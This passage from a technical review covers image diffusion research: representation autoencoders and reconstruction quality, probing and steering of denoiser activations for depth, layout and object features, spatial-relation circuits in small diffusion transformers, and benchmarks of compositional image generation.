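The width requirement also depends on what the denoiser predicts. In *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider latents that lie close to a small subspace of the full space. A denoiser that predicts velocity must also reproduce the noise outside that subspace, which contains no information about the picture. If it predicts the clean latents instead, it can ignore that noise, and the velocity can be computed from its prediction. In the single-picture test, the clean latents are constant, so a bound of this kind for predicting them would be zero at any width. The theorem is correct for the denoisers it describes, but it doesn't apply to every diffusion model. On two encoders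 with good reconstruction, Feng and colleagues got better text-to-image results by predicting clean latents.

Zheng and colleagues completed the original system with two more changes. The decoder had been trained only on exact latents, so they added noise to its training inputs, which improved FID to 4.28 but worsened rFID from 0.49 to 0.57. They also attached a two-layer head, 2,048 numbers wide, to the denoiser to avoid widening all of it. FID fell to 2.16 after 80 passes through ImageNet and to 1.51 after 800. With guidance, which uses a weaker generator to steer the stronger one, it reached 1.13. On SD-VAE latents, the same head worsened FID from 7.13 to 11.70.

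RAE's advantage over the best conventional autoencoder is smaller than its advantage over SD-VAE. REPA-E, a method that tunes the autoencoder and generator together with help from recognition features, reached an FID of 1.15 with guidance. These scores come from sets with exactly 50 pictures per category. When Zheng and colleagues drew the categories at random, RAE and REPA-E scored about the same, at 1.28 and 1.26. RAE has a clearer advantage in training speed. After 80 passes through the training data, its FID without guidance was 2.16, compared with 3.46 for REPA-E.

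### Lost colour, lettering and texture

Zheng and colleagues say that their reconstructions are better than SD-VAE's, because rFID is lower. But rFID only compares whole sets of pictures.

The ranking reverses on PSNR, which compares each picture with its original. In *DecQ*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 19.13 for the DINOv2 version of RAE and 26.90 for SD-VAE, so RAE's squared error was about six times as large. Its reconstructions changed background colours, broke up lettering and lost fine texture. *DecQ* also found RAE slightly worse on rFID, at 0.69 against 0.61. The claim that RAE reconstructs images better therefore doesn't hold for DINOv2.

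Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to how such encoders learn. Training that rewards features for staying the same across altered versions of a picture makes those features less sensitive to colour and texture. Slightly yellower grass, for example, hardly matters for recognising a dog in a field.

Much of the missing detail is still present earlier in the network. DecQ adds eight tokens that collect information from earlier layers of the frozen DINOv2, which raised PSNR to 22.76. The generator produces these tokens along with the others, and its FID improved to 1.41 without guidance and 1.05 with it. The extra tokens receive information about the picture only through DINOv2, so the detail must have survived into those layers before later ones discarded it or made it hard to decode. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead supplements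 DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with a small second encoder that works directly on the picture. Without this encoder, the reconstructions also lost colour and fine detail.

*Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) improves reconstruction more simply, by summing the features of the last several layers. This keeps the code the same size and doesn't require retraining the encoder. In *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026), averaging all 23 layers used from a large DINOv3 gives a PSNR of 27.04, about the same as SD-VAE's in the DecQ comparison. Poor reconstruction therefore comes mostly from using only the last layer.

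Feng and colleagues found that a code with more detail varies in fewer directions. They counted the principal directions that accounted for 90% of the variance in the features of 200,000 image patches, a number they call the effective dimension.

| Encoder | Numbers per token | Effective dimension | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base size | 768 | 507 | 18.85 |
| SigLIP2, base size | 768 | 460 | 19.10 |
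| MAE, base size | 768 | 103 | 28.13 |
| DINOv2, large | 1,024 | 672 | 17.34 |
| DINOv2, large, retrained to reconstruct | 1,024 | 129 | 29.12 |

The last two rows are the most convincing because both start from the same network. Retraining it to reconstruct images cut the effective dimension by four fifths and made the images far more accurate. Feng and colleagues suggest that natural images occupy a small part of pixel space, and that a code which follows the pixels closely takes on the same shape.

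Effective dimension describes how a code's variance is spread across directions, which matters for training a generator. It doesn't measure how much information the code contains, so a code with a low effective dimension can still contain a lot. In MAE, 103 directions account for 90% of the variance, but it takes 578 to reach 99%, and the letters on a sign may well depend on directions that vary very little.

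### The gap between reconstruction and generation

MAE had the best reconstructions of the three original encoders but the worst generated images. Even with the noise-trained decoder, its FID was 8.38, compared with 4.28 for DINOv2. When Singh and colleagues compared 27 encoders, those with higher linear-probe accuracy tended to give better generated images. The correlation was strong (0.81 in magnitude), but encoders that do well on the probe may have other advantages.

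Shi and colleagues suggest why separating categories could help. Given noisy latents, a denoiser has to predict the average direction towards all the clean latents they could have come from. If dogs and buses are mixed together in the latent space, that average points somewhere between them and helps little, but if each has its own region, most of the candidates lie in roughly the same direction. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional toy example, so the explanation is plausible but not yet demonstrated.

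Many researchers have concluded that detail is simply hard for a generator to learn. Du and colleagues argue that a mismatch between generator and decoder causes much of the trouble. The generator's training treats errors in all directions as equally bad. The decoder doesn't. It may ignore a large error in one direction and turn a tiny one in another into a visible flaw. To a first approximation, the expected squared pixel error is

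tr(G C)

where G describes how sensitive the decoder is to each direction and C describes how large the generator's errors are there. The trace, tr, adds up the products.

Du and colleagues tested this without changing the information in the code. They kept the 23-layer code and its decoder, but trained the generator on the output of the decoder's first linear layer, which stretches the directions that matter most to the decoder. Reconstructions of real pictures stayed the same, yet guided FID improved from 1.25 to 1.07. In another test, they kept the generated latents and replaced only the decoder with one trained to tolerate missing layers. Unguided FID fell from 3.01 to 2.21, so those latents could already be decoded into better pictures than the old decoder produced.

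The same change to the generator gave an FID of 0.984 on a less detailed code made from seven layers, so the 23-layer code is still slightly harder to generate from. Geometry explains a good part of the conflict, but perhaps not all of it.

The need for both recognition features and pixel information is easier to see with fewer tokens. *DC-SAE* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shrank each side of the image by a factor of 32, twice the usual factor for an RAE. Recognition features alone gave a PSNR of only about 15 and an FID of 7.15. A code from a newly trained pixel encoder gave an FID of 11.04, and combining the two lowered the FID to 4.27.

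### The same codes in an autoregressive model

*RAE-AR* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recognition features also suit a model that produces an image one token at a time. The model generates the grid row by row. At each position, a small diffusion network turns the main model's output into the next vector, so the method doesn't require a codebook.

| Code | PSNR | FID at first | FID after changes |
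|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional autoencoder | 26.18 | 3.24 | not applied |
| DINOv2 | 19.20 | 15.14 | 7.49 |
| SigLIP2 | 19.66 | 34.08 | 6.09 |
| MAE | 29.44 | 67.64 | 9.08 |

The biggest problem was that errors accumulated. In training, the model always continues from correct tokens, but during generation it continues from its own, so a small mistake in the dog's ear affects the tokens that follow. Each token is a vector of 768 numbers, which leaves a lot of room for mistakes. Yu and colleagues added noise to the training tokens so that the model would learn to continue from imperfect ones. They also rescaled each token to the same mean and variance. Rescaling alone made results with DINOv2 and SigLIP2 slightly worse, but it helped when combined with the noise.

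Yu and colleagues describe the final results as comparable to those of conventional autoencoders. That is true of one, VA-VAE, which had an FID of 5.98 and whose latents were also aligned with recognition features. The plain autoencoder's FID was still little more than half that of the best RAE. The improved models also covered less of the variety in real photographs. Recall, which measures this coverage, fell from 0.518 to 0.335 for SigLIP2, compared with 0.649 for the plain autoencoder. Features that make objects easy to recognise can greatly speed up diffusion training and still be poorly suited to a model that generates images token by token.

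### Generating pixels without an autoencoder

If a code as large as the picture can work, a generator might not need a separate code. Zheng and colleagues' pixel models did poorly, but their denoiser was designed for latents and trained briefly. Models designed for pixels have since improved a lot, but in June 2026 *DiffusionBench* (2026) still found three of them much worse than latent models, both on ImageNet and at following text prompts.

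By November, *Scale as a Modality* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had reached a guided FID of 1.43 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels and 1.44 at 512 by 512. Its network divides the same noisy picture into patches of several sizes, from 16 by 16 pixels down to single pixels. The large patches go through every layer, the smaller ones join at later layers, and patches of different sizes exchange information. In the dog photograph, the network can use the large patches to determine the dog's position before it uses the small ones to work out the fur. The final prediction comes directly from the single-pixel stream, so there is no decoder and no reconstruction error.

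This result is better than the original DiT's 2.27 on SD-VAE latents, but not as good as RAE's 1.13. Fine detail has been persistently difficult for simpler pixel models that use only large patches. *Rethinking the design space of Vanilla Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) addresses this by freezing the main model after training and then training a small refining network.

Some latent generators can also produce good images without a large separate decoder. *Decoding Without a Decoder* (2026) fine-tunes them to predict pixels through a linear layer, which slightly improved FID, from 1.38 to 1.36 for a model built on SD-VAE and from 1.12 to 1.06 for REPA-E.

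A recognition network can still influence an image generator that has no autoencoder. Chen and colleagues' generator outputs pixels, but during training they add a loss that pulls its activations for the large patches towards DINOv2's features of the clean picture. The generator therefore learns from DINOv2 how to organise what the picture contains.

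## Depth, layout and style inside the denoising network

Stable Diffusion can draw a convincing picture of a dog in a field with trees behind it, although it was given no depth measurements during training. It might do this just by imitating patterns of colour and texture. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) tested whether the model's denoiser also computes which parts of a picture are near, and whether this information affects the generated image.

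The denoiser in early versions of Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, a network whose first half shrinks the grid of activations in stages, from 64 by 64 positions to 8 by 8 at the bottleneck, and whose second half enlarges it back to 64 by 64. The network's 16 self-attention layers let each position take in information from all the others.

### Reading depth from activations

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each. They kept 617 after discarding pictures that were explicit, corrupted, flat (such as black-and-white comics) or without a clear main object. Generated pictures come without true depths, so they used two existing networks to label the pictures. MiDaS estimates the relative depth of every pixel, and TRACER outlines the most prominent object.

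They trained separate linear probes for every self-attention layer and every step, using 246 of the pictures, and tested them on the other 371. At each position in the grid, one probe estimates depth and another classifies the position as foreground or background. Each probe uses the same weights at every position, so it can't easily score well by memorising where objects usually are.

The foreground score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two areas divided by the sum of those areas, so 1 is a perfect match. The depth score is an average error, so lower is better.

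| Activations | Foreground, step 5 | Foreground, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, second half | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Image autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoiser with random weights, best layer | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The random network controls for what a probe can learn by itself, which here was very little. The autoencoder controls for what the latents already contain. Even after the last denoising step, probes on the autoencoder's activations predicted depth only slightly better than probes on the random network. The clean latents must contain depth information in some form, since MiDaS can estimate depth from the picture they decode to, but the denoiser makes that information much easier for a probe to read.

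Among the layers that Chen and colleagues list for the last step, the bottleneck had the highest depth error, 0.59. This may be partly because its 8 by 8 grid can only give a coarse depth map. Layers just before it had errors of 0.52 and 0.56, and layers just after it had errors of 0.47 to 0.52. Convolutional layers, which combine only neighbouring positions, generally did worse than self-attention layers.

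The information appears early. By the second step, the probes could outline the main object in pictures that still looked like noise to a person, and by the fifth they could recover the layout of a hotel room. MiDaS failed on the partly denoised pictures until step 11, but the comparison favors the denoiser, which learned from noisy pictures while MiDaS learned from clean ones. Given that training, the denoiser could be expected to form some early estimate of the layout, but it was less obvious that a linear probe would be enough to read it.

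Later work found that the best layers for reading such information are often in the middle. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) probed a recognition network and found depth easiest to read in layers 5 to 8. Later layers lost spatial detail as they specialised in classification. A linear probe slightly outperformed a nonlinear one with 257 times as many parameters. In diffusion models, too, activations become more useful for vision tasks from layer to layer, then less useful. *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (2026) argues that this pattern depends heavily on whether the denoiser predicts the noise, the clean picture or the velocity, so the best layer in one model may not be the best in another.

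### Moving an object by changing activations

A probe can read information that a network never uses, so Chen and colleagues also intervened on the activations. For each test picture, they made five randomly shifted copies of the main object's outline, each moved 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. They then adjusted activations in the second half of the denoiser until the foreground probes' output matched the shifted outline, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same.

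Across 1,855 new pictures, the object's median overlap with the shifted outline was 0.69. The original objects had an overlap of 0.46 with the same outlines. Shifting the whole depth map also worked, with a median error of 0.63 compared with 1.02 for the original pictures. Intervening in the first five steps was enough to change the foreground, and intervening in the first three was enough to change the depth. Late interventions couldn't move the object.

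In a few examples, Chen and colleagues added a second object to the depth map by hand. An object appeared at that place in the image and moved further away as they increased its depth, sometimes becoming blurred or smaller. This would be hard to explain if the probes had only found a side effect of texture.

They found the changes by computer optimisation, and Liu and Chen saw interventions found this way succeed through unusual pathways. Random changes of the same size would have been a useful control, though they would be unlikely to move an object to a chosen place. The experiment is good evidence that these activations can control layout, but weaker evidence that the denoiser normally sets the layout along exactly the directions the probes found.

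### h-space and the connections around it

The bottleneck of a U-Net looks like the natural place for a summary of the picture. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) named the bottleneck's activations h-space and used them to edit pictures without changing the models' weights. Each of their diffusion models was trained on one kind of picture, such as faces, dogs or churches.

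Each denoising step adds two terms that both depend on the denoiser's output. One, P, is the predicted clean picture, and the other, D, points back towards the current noisy picture. Kwon and colleagues showed that a shift in the output nearly cancels if it enters both terms, so they edited only P:

x_(t−1) = √α_(t−1) · P(h_t + Δh_t) + D(h_t)

Here x_(t−1) is the slightly cleaner picture, h_t is the bottleneck activations at step t, Δh_t is the edit, and α_(t−1) is a fixed number that depends on the noise level. They optimised the edit for a smile using CLIP, a network that scores how well pictures match text. The goal was to make the change in the picture match the difference between CLIP's representations of "smiling face" and "face", with a penalty for other changes.

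An h-space edit that made one face smile also made other faces smile. Scaling it up strengthened the smile, reversing it had the opposite effect, and adding two edits together changed both attributes. When Kwon and colleagues instead optimised an edit to the denoiser's output in the same way, it distorted other faces. In a study with 80 participants, people preferred the h-space edits to those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole generator, 95% of the time for ordinary facial attributes. They preferred them 63% of the time for changes unlike anything in the training photographs, such as turning a face into a Modigliani painting.

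CLIP defined what counts as a smile, so the result is weak evidence about whether the generator would have separated smiles from other attributes by itself. Each picture also corresponds to more than one point in the bottleneck, because the network produces new activations there at every denoising step. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) defines h-space as the bottleneck activations across all of these steps.

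Some information bypasses a U-Net's bottleneck through skip connections, which copy activations from the first half of the network directly to layers with the same grid size in the second half. These connections carry fine detail whose position the bottleneck's grid is too coarse to hold. In *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024) replaced all of one picture's bottleneck activations with another's to test how much information bypasses the bottleneck. The resulting images showed the person from the second picture with the colours and background of the first.

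The pictures were also badly distorted, and Jeong and colleagues found a likely reason. In normal generation, the overall size of the bottleneck activations correlates with the size of the matching skip activations, especially in early steps. When the two come from different pictures, the correlation is close to zero. Blending the two pictures' bottleneck activations while keeping their original size gave much cleaner results. The layers after the bottleneck evidently depend on the bottleneck and skip activations together.

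In Stable Diffusion 1, the denoising network's bottleneck has a lower spatial resolution than the latents the network denoises, but it holds five times as many numbers. It has 8 by 8 positions with 1,280 numbers each, or 81,920 in total.

*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that paintings by different artists form clusters in h-space that stay separate as noise increases. This suggests that the bottleneck also holds information about style. However, some of the separation may come from subject matter, because artists also differ in what they paint.

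### Swapping one layer at a time

Schaerf extended this kind of replacement from the bottleneck to every layer. She generated two pictures in parallel and, at every step, replaced one picture's activations at a single layer with the other's. She repeated this for each layer. In almost all the models she considered, replacing the activations at some layers changed the picture's structure, at others its content, and at others its surface details and colours.

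The content layers come before the surface layers in most models, but after them in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The most important layers are late in the first half of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, in the bottleneck and just after it in Stable Diffusion XL, and entirely in the second half of Kandinsky. Schaerf found the same division between content and surface layers in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, which use transformers instead of U-Nets. She cites the differences in layer order and position as evidence against the Platonic representation hypothesis, the proposal that large models converge on similar representations.

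This result is compatible with the depth probes doing best in the second half of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The layer that determines the layout may not be the one where a probe detects it most easily, because later layers receive its output and can make the same information clearer. Swapping a whole layer also transfers everything in it and may disturb its match with the skip connections, so the experiment can locate broad influences on a picture but not individual variables such as depth.

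None of the other spaces met all four of Schaerf's expectations of a latent space either.

| Space | Dense | Smooth | Organised | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | Yes | Partly | No | Composition only |
| Text-encoder vectors | Mostly | Mostly | Not visually | Yes, except the end-of-sentence vector |
| Autoencoder code | No | No | No | "Purely arbitrary" |

The last entry is puzzling, since the decoder computes the whole picture from the autoencoder's code. Schaerf concludes that relevance in the denoiser is split across steps and layers. Each step has its own activations, and no single layer determines the picture, whereas in many older image generators a single vector does.

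### Taking activations apart

A probe can only look for something a researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder instead searches for recurring patterns in the activations without labels. It differs from an image autoencoder in that its code is longer than its input, but only a few values in the code are active at once. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the basic form:

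z = S(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector at one position, and z is the longer code. The function S sets most of the code's values to zero, for example by keeping only the largest. The reconstruction x̂ adds up learned directions, the columns of W_dec, each scaled by its value in the code. Training adjusts the weights, W, and offsets, b, to make x̂ close to x. For a patch of a red dress, the code might have one nonzero value for red and another for folded cloth. Researchers call these values features.

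The features come out of training numbered but unlabeled, so a person or a language model usually looks at the image regions where a feature is most active and describes what they have in common. To steer a generator, the researcher adds the feature's direction to the activations, or reduces its contribution, and generates the picture again.

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two diffusion transformers. To match features with words, they collected the 64 image patches, all from different pictures, that most activated each feature. They then averaged the patches' vectors from SigLIP2, which places pictures and text in a shared space. A search for "red dress" returns the feature whose average is closest to the phrase's vector. Because that feature may represent dresses instead of redness, they also tried subtracting the vector for "dress" from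 the query.

Reconstruction accuracy was a poor predictor of how many features could be named. One sparse autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance in the activations but used only 1.5% of its features. Xu and colleagues sampled features from it and found that 0.5% of them were active in enough pictures for the search.

Names based on the most active examples are often imprecise too. A feature active on striped wings might respond to the presence of stripes or to their density, and the top examples can look the same in both cases. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested such names on recognition networks by giving a language model a description of a feature and two similar pictures, and asking which picture activated the feature more. The model was right 59 to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For DINOv3 features on bird photographs,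 accuracy rose from 63% to 75% when, instead of a description, the model saw examples of high and low activation, along with pictures decoded after the feature had been weakened or strengthened.

### What happened when researchers steered the features

Xu and colleagues tested their names for the features on 1,000 edits, such as giving a table a wooden surface. They added a single feature's direction within the object's outline and measured how much better the region matched the request. For comparison, they used the full difference in activations between the original picture and one generated from the desired prompt. When the search subtracted the object's name, single features achieved on average 69 to 82% of the full difference's improvement, depending on the generator.

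This result looks better than it would in practice because Xu and colleagues picked the best strength for each edit after seeing the scores, and used SigLIP2 both to find the features and to judge the pictures. The edits also changed things outside the object. On one generator, subtracting the object's name improved the match but increased these unwanted changes for all 15 sparse autoencoders they tested. The patches that activate a feature don't determine everything its direction does when added back.

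Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, used human annotators who didn't know which intervention had produced a picture. They studied FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer whose early layers keep separate activations for the prompt and the picture. They trained transcoders, which predict the output of part of a layer from that part's input, instead of ordinary sparse autoencoders. This let them trace which earlier features raise or lower a later one.

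Some features' names matched their effects well. Suppressing the features for cats removed the cat from 89% of pictures. Suppressing the features for dogs removed the dog from 29 of 36 pictures, but produced a cat in only one. Tracing the connections revealed another feature, active on the word "dog", that inhibited the cat features. When Mazur and colleagues reversed this feature and also suppressed the dog features, 36% of the dogs became cats.

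They got a similar result with colour. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 tends to draw a red one, and across eight such prompts it produced the requested colour 36% of the time. Suppressing the feature for red raised this to 56%. Suppressing three more features that linked the objects to red raised it to 82%, but destroyed the object in 14% of pictures. For a blue strawberry, it destroyed the object every time. A feature can be accurately named and still be too small a part of the mechanism to change the picture reliably.

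These successes don't show how well a typical feature can be steered. Mazur and colleagues picked promising cases from about 2,000 features, although they did so before knowing whether the interventions would work. The features they traced accounted for only 46% of the input to an average picture feature, and reconstruction and truncation errors made up another 30%.

The timing of an intervention matters as much as the choice of feature. Over four denoising steps, the share of traced influence from the prompt's activations fell from 90% to 5%. Suppressing the prompt's cat features during the first two steps removed the cat 72% of the time, but suppressing them during the last two never did. Chen and colleagues similarly found that only early interventions could move an object.

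*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) shows that an object can still appear in the finished picture after an edit removes it from one layer. Baker searched for sparse features of 20 kinds of object in SDXL-Turbo, a fast U-Net generator. For each object, he looked for the weakest edit after which a probe on the same layer would detect it in no more than 5% of the patches where it had been visible. With these edits, a classifier failed to recognise the object in the finished picture 68% of the time. Choosing edit strengths by generating and checking pictures raised this to 83%. Baker notes that later layers and the prompt can restore what an edit removes. Depth, outlines, colours and objects can each be read and changed inside a denoiser, but the information is spread over its layers and steps. No single space tested holds the meaning of the whole picture.

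## How a diffusion model draws one object above another

Depth and layout are properties of a whole scene. A prompt such as "red square above blue circle" also specifies how two objects relate. Swapping the objects gives "blue circle above red square", which uses the same words to describe the opposite arrangement.

Suppose a text encoder gave each word a vector for its meaning and added the vectors up:

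v(red) + v(square) + v(above) + v(blue) + v(circle)

Addition ignores order, so the reversed prompt has the same sum, as do "blue square above red circle" and "red circle above blue square". To choose between the four pictures these prompts describe, a generator needs information about which object is on top and which colour each shape has. Researchers call matching colours to shapes in this way attribute binding.

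Most image generators keep a separate vector for each token, and the denoiser draws on these vectors through cross-attention. Each position i in the picture computes a weight a_ij for every token j and receives a weighted sum of the information v_j from the tokens:

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

The top of the canvas can take more from "square" and the bottom more from "circle". But the weights depend only on what the token vectors contain. If those vectors hold no information about word order, shuffling the prompt has no effect, so all four prompts still lead to the same picture.

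### Learning to place coloured shapes

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small diffusion transformers from scratch to study this problem. They made 10,000 pictures, each showing two different shapes (circle, square or triangle), one red and one blue, on a grey background. Captions such as "red square is above blue circle" used eight relations: above, below, left, right and the four diagonals. The wording varied, and each colour word was missing half the time.

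Some of the models used T5, a pretrained language model whose vector for each word already reflects the rest of the sentence. A second group used a fixed random vector for each token, plus a position vector marking its place in the sentence. A third group used random vectors without position vectors. With random vectors, "above" is no more similar to "below" than to "circle", so the denoiser has to learn what the words mean from the pictures.

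| Text vectors | Colours | Shapes | Binding | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with positions | 92.8% | 87.7% | 85.5% | 84.3% |
| T5 | 89.2% | 85.7% | 82.0% | 80.8% |
| Random, without positions | 89.9% | 85.9% | 41.5% | 20.7% |

Without positions, the model still drew the right colours and shapes but often combined them wrongly. Its measured score was almost exactly what choosing at random among the four arrangements would give, which is the right one a quarter of the time, or in about 21% of all pictures after accounting for wrong shapes.

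Random vectors with positions did slightly better than T5, so this small task requires word order but no prior knowledge of language. The models learned colours first, then shapes, then binding, and relations last. With T5, they learned faster and the stages were closer together. The smallest model, with three layers and random vectors, drew the right colours in 53% of pictures but the right relation in only 9%.

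### Marking the canvas and filling it in

Each cross-attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes its own weights. Wang and colleagues searched more than 10 million attention maps for heads that connect relation words or shape words to particular parts of the picture. They found a two-stage circuit in the random-vector model.

The first stage depends mainly on one head in layer 2. It compares the vector p_i for each position on the canvas with the vector e for the relation word:

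score = (W_Q p_i) · (W_K e)

W_Q and W_K are the attention head's learned query and key weights. For "above", the head's score is highest at the top of the canvas and falls smoothly towards the bottom. The score map for "below and right" is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". The head is active from the first denoising step, when the canvas is still pure noise, and tags the positions where the first object in the prompt should go.

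The second stage uses a head in layer 4, which is most active between steps 4 and 8 of 14. For the prompt "red square above blue circle", this head passes information from "square" to the tagged positions and from "circle" to the positions of the other object. The first head tags the upper part of the canvas, and the second supplies the shape to draw there.

Wang and colleagues then removed each head's contribution in turn. Without the first head's attention to relation words, relation accuracy fell from 67% to 33%. Random guessing among eight relations would score 12.5%, so some information about the relation still reached the picture by other routes. Without the second head's attention to object words, shape accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. Removing any other single head had little effect.

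To check that the two heads work in sequence, they added the first head's output to plain position vectors and passed the result to the second head. The tagged positions attended to "square", but untagged positions did so only weakly.

This model has a vector for "above" and tags on the canvas, and the spatial relation comes from which positions take information from which words. It doesn't need a single vector that represents a square above a circle, so someone searching latent space for a region that contains all the "above" pictures could miss this mechanism, even in a model that places the shapes correctly.

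### How T5 changes the circuit

The T5 model performs about as well but works differently. When Wang and colleagues blocked the denoiser's access to the relation word, the pictures hardly changed. Blocking the first shape word lowered relation accuracy by 15%, and blocking the second lowered shape, binding and relation accuracy by 50%. T5 mixes information about "red square above" into the vector for "circle" before the denoiser receives the prompt.

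They approximated the vector for the second shape word as a sum of four parts:

V ≈ V_shape2 + V_colour2 + V_shape1 + V_relation

Together, the four parts accounted for 73% of the variance in T5's vectors. The relation part accounted for 12%, and for 21% after the denoiser first processed the text. For the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", subtracting the part for "lower left" and adding three times the part for "lower right" moved the objects to match the new relation without changing their shapes or colours.

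In this model, the relation has a direction in the text encoder's latent space. The denoiser still has to turn that direction into a layout. A head in layer 3 does this by producing a gradient across the canvas, much as the first head does in the random-vector model.

The T5 circuit was fragile. Changing the prompt to "red square is above the blue circle" lowered relation accuracy from 80.8% to 49.8%, or from 74.9% to 30.6% under stricter scoring. The shapes and colours were still correct, and binding improved. With random vectors, the same change raised relation accuracy slightly, from 84.3% to 86.2%.

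The model tended to put the first object too far left. Across all eight relations, the average horizontal offset between the two objects should be zero, but the first object was on average 34 pixels to the left of the second in images 128 pixels wide. Adding "the" to the prompt had shifted T5's vector for the second shape partly along the directions that the denoiser uses for relations.

Wang and colleagues conclude that getting all its information from one token makes the circuit brittle, but their results with CLIP's text encoder complicate this. The CLIP models also relied mainly on the second shape word, yet adding "the" raised the larger model's relation accuracy from 75.9% to 78.2%. The brittleness therefore depends on how a particular encoder responds to the extra word, and may also depend on the training captions, which never included "the" in that position.

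It's also unclear how far the toy circuits apply to full-sized generators. Wang and colleagues tested PixArt-Sigma, an existing generator, on 30 pairs of objects and found non-trivial accuracy for only eight. For "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the spatial information came from the relation word and some from the nouns, unlike in the toy T5 model. That result comes from a single prompt, so it is weak evidence of how the generator usually behaves.

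### Relations, counting and binding in current generators

Short prompts about one or two objects no longer seriously test the best image generators. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge pictures made for GenEval, a widely used benchmark of such prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, got 42.5% right, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 96.7% when a language model first expanded the prompts. GenEval's automatic scoring gave the Google model only 82.1%, partly because its object detector fails on unusual scenes. In one case, the detector mistook a toothbrush correctly placed above a bus for a bird.

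A new benchmark combines three to ten requirements in a prompt, such as "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Human judges checked each requirement separately.

| Generator | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 55.1% | 30.4% | 22.3% | 11.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 88.4% | 68.3% | 55.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1% | 85.6% | 70.3% | 60.2% |
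| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0% | 91.4% | 70.1% | 70.2% |

Many of the attribute errors were binding errors, where the right colour or material appeared on the wrong object. Gemini satisfied every requirement in 58% of the prompts with three requirements and 4% of those with ten. Multiplying its average accuracies for the ten requirements in the flamingo prompt gives about 22%, so the requirements seem to be harder to meet together.

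In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey of such failures, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) describe the same interference. They argue that continuous attention is unsuited to discrete logic and that scaling alone can't solve the problem. Position accuracy rose from 12% to 70% in about three years, which makes their pessimism hard to justify fully. But newer generators also have better training data and captions, so the rise doesn't show what scaling alone would achieve.

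Harder tests still show large gaps in models' spatial ability. *Everything in Its Place* (2026) gave GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image overall scores of 60.5 and 61.7, but their scores in its ten spatial categories ranged from about 30 to 82. In *GenPuzzle* (2026), Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 96.15 on Sudoku but 2.07 on spatial generation, where the best of the three models tested scored 17.26.

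*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 especially difficult prompts, such as requests for 23 dice that add up to 131 or a compass needle pointing at the setting sun. The best image generator, Nano Banana Pro, met all the requirements in 23.9% of the tasks that could be scored. Its score was 17.1% on quantity and precision and 11.2% on spatial and 3D reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code to draw the pictures, scored 40.5% overall and 40.8% on quantity, though its pictures were less attractive. Code can give every object exact coordinates and count with a loop, whereas a diffusion model has to work out the arrangement while removing noise.

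### Where the relation gets lost

Researchers disagree about which part of the system is most at fault. Wang and colleagues suspect the text encoder and suggest that improving it may help more than changing the denoiser.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, provide some evidence that the text side is at fault. They trained the Qwen-Image architecture on structured descriptions with separate fields for objects, positions, depth and relations, which a language model fills in from the user's prompt. This system scored 72.5 on GenEval 2's automatic measure for whole prompts, compared with 56.2 for a version trained on ordinary prose descriptions of the same images with the same budget.

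The structured descriptions also contained more information, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the gain isn't due to format alone. They included the coordinates of a box around each object, so the language model had already turned "above" into numbers before the image generator received "red square above blue circle". The experiment therefore shows that a better description helps, but it doesn't isolate a fault in the encoder.

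Better prompts don't always improve spatial reasoning. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the image model's overall score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%, but its score for spatial and 3D reasoning fell from 18.4% to 12.5%.

Some generators write out a plan before drawing, so planning errors can be separated from drawing errors. *The Plan, Not the Decoder* (Gonuguntla, 2026) studied GoT-R1-1B, an autoregressive model that writes a description with a box for each object and then produces image tokens. About 94% of the pictures followed the relation in the plan, but roughly one plan in five had the relation wrong. The planner was right about 98% of the time for "left" but only about 54% for "right", even when the two phrasings described the same layout. It tended to put the first object mentioned near the top left.

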